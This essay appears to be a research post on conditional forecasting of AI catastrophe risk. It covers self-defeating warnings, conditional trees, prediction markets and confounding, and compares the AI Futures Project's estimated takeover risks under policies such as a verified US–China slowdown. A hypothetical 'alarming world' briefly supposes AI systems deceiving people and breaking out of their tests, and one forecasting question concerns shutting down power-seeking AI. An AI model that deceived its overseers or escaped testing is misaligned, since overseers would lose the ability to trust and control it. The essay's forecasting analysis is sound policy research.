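A P(doom) of 38% leaves out most of this. If an international agreement became more likely, and 20 points of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A, P(doom) would fall to about 31% even though the risk under each plan stayed the same. It would fall just as far if a technical advance cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to 28%. The 38% figure also doesn't show that an official who could move the world from Plan D to Plan C would lower the risk by 25 points.

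P(doom) also includes a guess about how people will respond to danger. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doubted that AI would ever kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore give different estimates if only one of them trusts governments to react. The lower estimate depends on that reaction, so it would no longer hold if officials treated it as a reason to do nothing.

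### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose the risk is 40% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and that it will act only if experts publish a figure above 10%. If they publish 40%, the government acts and the risk falls to 5%. If they publish 5%, it does nothing and the risk stays at 40%. Any single figure they publish will be wrong. If they publish both conditional forecasts, both remain correct whatever the government does.

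A warning that prevents a catastrophe also looks like a mistake afterward. If the experts published a 40% risk of catastrophe and none followed, their Brier score would be 0.16, while a skeptic who said 1% would score 0.0001 (lower is better). The public might trust the skeptic next time. But the absence of a catastrophe would not prove that the warning worked, since the danger may never have been as great as the experts thought.

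Forecasters who care about the outcome have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose instead that the government's chance of acting is always twice the published risk. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is then about 23.5%, which gives the government a 47% chance of acting. If the forecasters publish 40%, the government has an 80% chance of acting and the risk falls to 12%. Exaggerating reduces the risk, but only as long as people believe the forecasters.

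### Ways of asking the question

The simplest method is to ask forecasters for the same probability under two opposite conditions. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks how likely human extinction from AI is by 2100 with and without each of four possible earlier events. At a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, about 20 forecasters and specialists estimated the effects of government policies and of coordination between companies. Their median probability that more than ten organizations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the answers as authoritative.

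The median expert forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute is a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Nobody can simply choose the pace of progress, so these figures are only indirect evidence about policy.

A conditional tree links several such questions, starting with near-term events and ending with the outcome being forecast. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast. A question scored well if its answer would, on average, settle a large share of their uncertainty, so an event that would greatly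 change their forecast still scored poorly if it was very unlikely.

| Question | Share of uncertainty about extinction it would settle |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems take basic rights or assets from many people in a country by 2030? | 3.55% |
| Will developers have to shut down an AI that seeks power? | 1.59% |
| Will there be restrictions on computing power? (popular platform question) | 0.13% |

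Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms. Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty. The superforecasters were few and fairly skeptical about AI risk, and they made some of the forecasts in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues also did not require one event to cause the next, so the trees are more useful for identifying warning signs than for estimating what a policy would achieve.

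Conditional prediction markets replace the survey with bets. A trader might pay 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe follows a pause, and get the 20 cents back if there is no pause. The price implies a 20% risk given a pause, and a second market gives the risk without one. Nobody could collect after human extinction, so these markets work only for smaller disasters. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, notes that each contract also needs enough trading to produce an accurate price, and suggests that AI companies give employees money to trade in internal markets. Conditional markets on AI catastrophe have been proposed but seem to have produced few useful prices.

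Scenario models describe in detail how a policy might unfold. In Lawfare, "scenario scrutiny" means testing a proposal by writing out how it would work in practice. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, from a slump in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can check how their policies would perform in each. A policy that does reasonably well in all five may be a good choice even if nobody knows how likely each one is.

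### The AI Futures Project's estimates

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call it a recommendation rather than a prediction, but they also estimated the risk under this plan and several alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the results. The risks are *AI 2040* co-author Eli Lifland's estimates for policies attempted from early 2029, and the last column gives the range of five authors' views.

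| Policy | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover | Chance the policy happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China's program and use the lead for safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
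| Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but confident that the verified slowdown is much better than the other policies listed here. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the slowdown at roughly 15%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and thinks every alternative is worse. A government choosing between a slowdown and a race could use their shared ranking without knowing whose risk estimate is right.

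In August, the AI Futures Project gave a simpler comparison between developing AI at full speed and developing it under a safety-case regime. In that regime, independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate the risk from each company's planned work, and the government sets a limit on it. In the project's example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75% at full speed and about 40% under the regime, with the United States still ahead of China. The project offered these figures "for the sake of example" as judgments such assessors might reach, and Gan used them as inputs on that basis. No government has tried the regime, so the figures don't measure how well safety cases work.

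The AI Futures Project translates the 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. If the rules stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the combined risk would reach 60%, so a monthly limit also needs a limit on the total. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1% a month is extremely high. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic aircraft failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

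Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. An early sign might be that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, and a late sign might be that more than a billion people are dead. The late sign is easier to agree on, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before it appeared. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder but harder to abuse in this way.

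### When a pause looks dangerous

Even a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast can mislead a government about what a policy would do. Suppose the world could turn out to be either calm or alarming, and that in the alarming world AI systems often deceive people and break out of their tests. Governments are much more likely to pause in the alarming world, and a pause would halve the risk in either.

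| World | Probability | Chance of a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 30% | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Calm | 70% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Out of 100 such cases, there will be a pause in 31, and 24 of those will be in the alarming world. The risk given a pause is therefore

(24 × 25% + 7 × 5%)/31 ≈ 20%

Of the 69 cases without a pause, only six are in the alarming world, so the risk given no pause is

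(6 × 50% + 63 × 10%)/69 ≈ 13%

The risk would be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%, if the government never paused, and 11% if it always did. A minister who compared the two forecasts might still conclude that a pause adds seven points of risk. Similarly, hospital patients are more likely to die than people at home, mostly because they were ill when they arrived. Statisticians call this problem confounding. P(doom) in this example is about 16%, and a reader can't work out either the 22% or the 11% from that number alone.

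Confounding can also make a policy look useless. If a pause cut the risk by two-thirds instead of half, the forecasts would be almost equal, at 13.7% with a pause and 13.5% without one. This might partly explain why McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters found the question about computing restrictions so uninformative, though they may simply have thought restrictions would make little difference.

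Forecasts can also overstate a policy's effect. If the United States and China could agree on a verified slowdown, they would probably also trust each other more and take AI risk more seriously. Some of the 47-point gap between the slowdown and the race in Lifland's estimates could come from those differences rather than from the agreement itself.

### Separating the policy from the world

One remedy is to ask forecasters about each state of the world separately. In the example, they would give 25% and 50% for the alarming world and 5% and 10% for the calm one. Weighting these by the probability of each world gives the correct 11% and 22%.

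Separating the cases works only if forecasters can tell the worlds apart. Suppose they must rely on a warning sign that identifies the world correctly 80% of the time, while governments know which world they are in. Forecasters who separate the cases by this sign and average the results estimate the risk at 18% with a pause and 15% without one, so the pause still looks harmful. Adding more signs would help, but forecasters would have to answer many more questions, and some combinations of signs would be so rare that they would have little basis for an answer.

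Another remedy is to randomize some decisions. If a government promised to let a lottery decide on a pause in one case out of 20, forecasters could estimate the risk for each result of the lottery. A pause chosen by lottery would be no more likely in the alarming world, so accurate forecasts would show the true 11% and 22%. A government is unlikely to decide on a national pause this way, but it could more easily use a lottery to choose which companies get an extra inspection, or which models get three more months of testing, and then compare the number of security failures with and without the measure. That would show whether the measure prevents small failures, which may have different causes from a takeover.

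Forecasters can also answer the causal question directly by estimating what would happen if a government imposed a pause on a certain date, whatever the evidence looked like by then. Abaluck says such forecasts are more relevant to decisions in principle but depend heavily on the details of the policy. He therefore proposes a more modest use for ordinary conditional forecasts. AI forecasting systems with access to companies' code and research notes would estimate the risk if current work continued, and a high estimate would trigger a pause until the estimated risk of resuming had fallen. A regulator could learn from these forecasts that some action is needed, but would need other evidence to choose which one.

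Abaluck's example of a properly specified forecast is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide by June 1, 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to developers before June 1, 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. Access to the model must also have been a substantial cause of the deaths. Without this kind of detail, a question about "a pause" could cover anything from a month without new training to a permanent ban.

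### The branch not taken

Only one branch of a conditional forecast happens, so the other can't be tested. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% risk without a pause and 5% with one, and the government pauses. The outcome can be used to test the 5%, but nobody will learn whether the 50% was reasonable, and the forecaster could have said 99% without changing their score. Someone who wants a pause can therefore exaggerate the risk of going without one, and if they get the pause, nothing will expose the exaggeration. Conditional markets have the same problem because they refund trades when the condition isn't met.

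Forecasters can still build a track record on related questions. Abaluck suggests testing them on frequent events, such as models' release dates and future benchmark scores, and security incidents short of disaster. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as their questions resolve from 2030 onward, whether forecasters change their estimates of extinction risk as much as they said they would. This would test how well forecasters predict their own updates, though someone who updates as predicted could still be wrong about the risk.

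Forecasters would get the most relevant practice from predicting the results of randomized trials, because a trial shows what happens both with and without a measure. Experience so far is discouraging, since academics did no better than simple rules at predicting how climate messages would affect tree planting. A forecaster who accurately predicted the results of many trials of AI safeguards would deserve more trust when predicting the effects of a pause, though the skill might not carry over.

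*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends building forecasts around conditional questions about investment, strategy and diplomacy, and agreeing in advance on signs that would require a revision. One such sign would be AI systems doing more than half of AI research. These signs would at least show when a scenario was out of date, even if nobody could score the forecasts for policies that were never adopted.

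### Whether conditional forecasts reduce fatalism

Conditional forecasts may discourage fatalism. A person who hears only that the risk is 22% doesn't learn whether anyone can lower it. If they also hear that a pause would cut it to 11%, they learn that a precaution works, and in the health experiments this kind of information made threats more persuasive.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether people respond differently to a forecast of AI risk when it also shows how a policy would change that risk. A researcher could tell one group that the risk is 22%, tell a second group that it is 22% without a pause and 11% with one, and give both a chance to write to a legislator. A third group could be told that a pause would cut the risk only to 21%, which would show whether people respond to the size of the reduction or just to being offered a remedy. The Harvard audience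 survey covered only the risk without a pause.

Conditional forecasts could also make some people more fatalistic. Someone who had assumed that a treaty would make AI safe would learn from Kokotajlo that even his preferred plan amounts to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". They might also notice that his colleagues give the plan at most a 15% chance of happening.

Even when every policy looks bad, the difference in risk between them affects how much a campaign can achieve. Lifland estimates that replacing a race with a verified slowdown would lower the risk by 47 percentage points, so a campaign that moved one point of probability from the race to the slowdown would lower P(doom) by almost half a point. If the risk were instead 97% under the race and 96% under the slowdown, the same campaign would lower P(doom) by only a hundredth of a point. Giving up on that campaign could then be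 rational, but prevention would not necessarily be hopeless. Forecasters can compare only the policies someone has thought of, and a person who has lost faith in those could still look for a better one.
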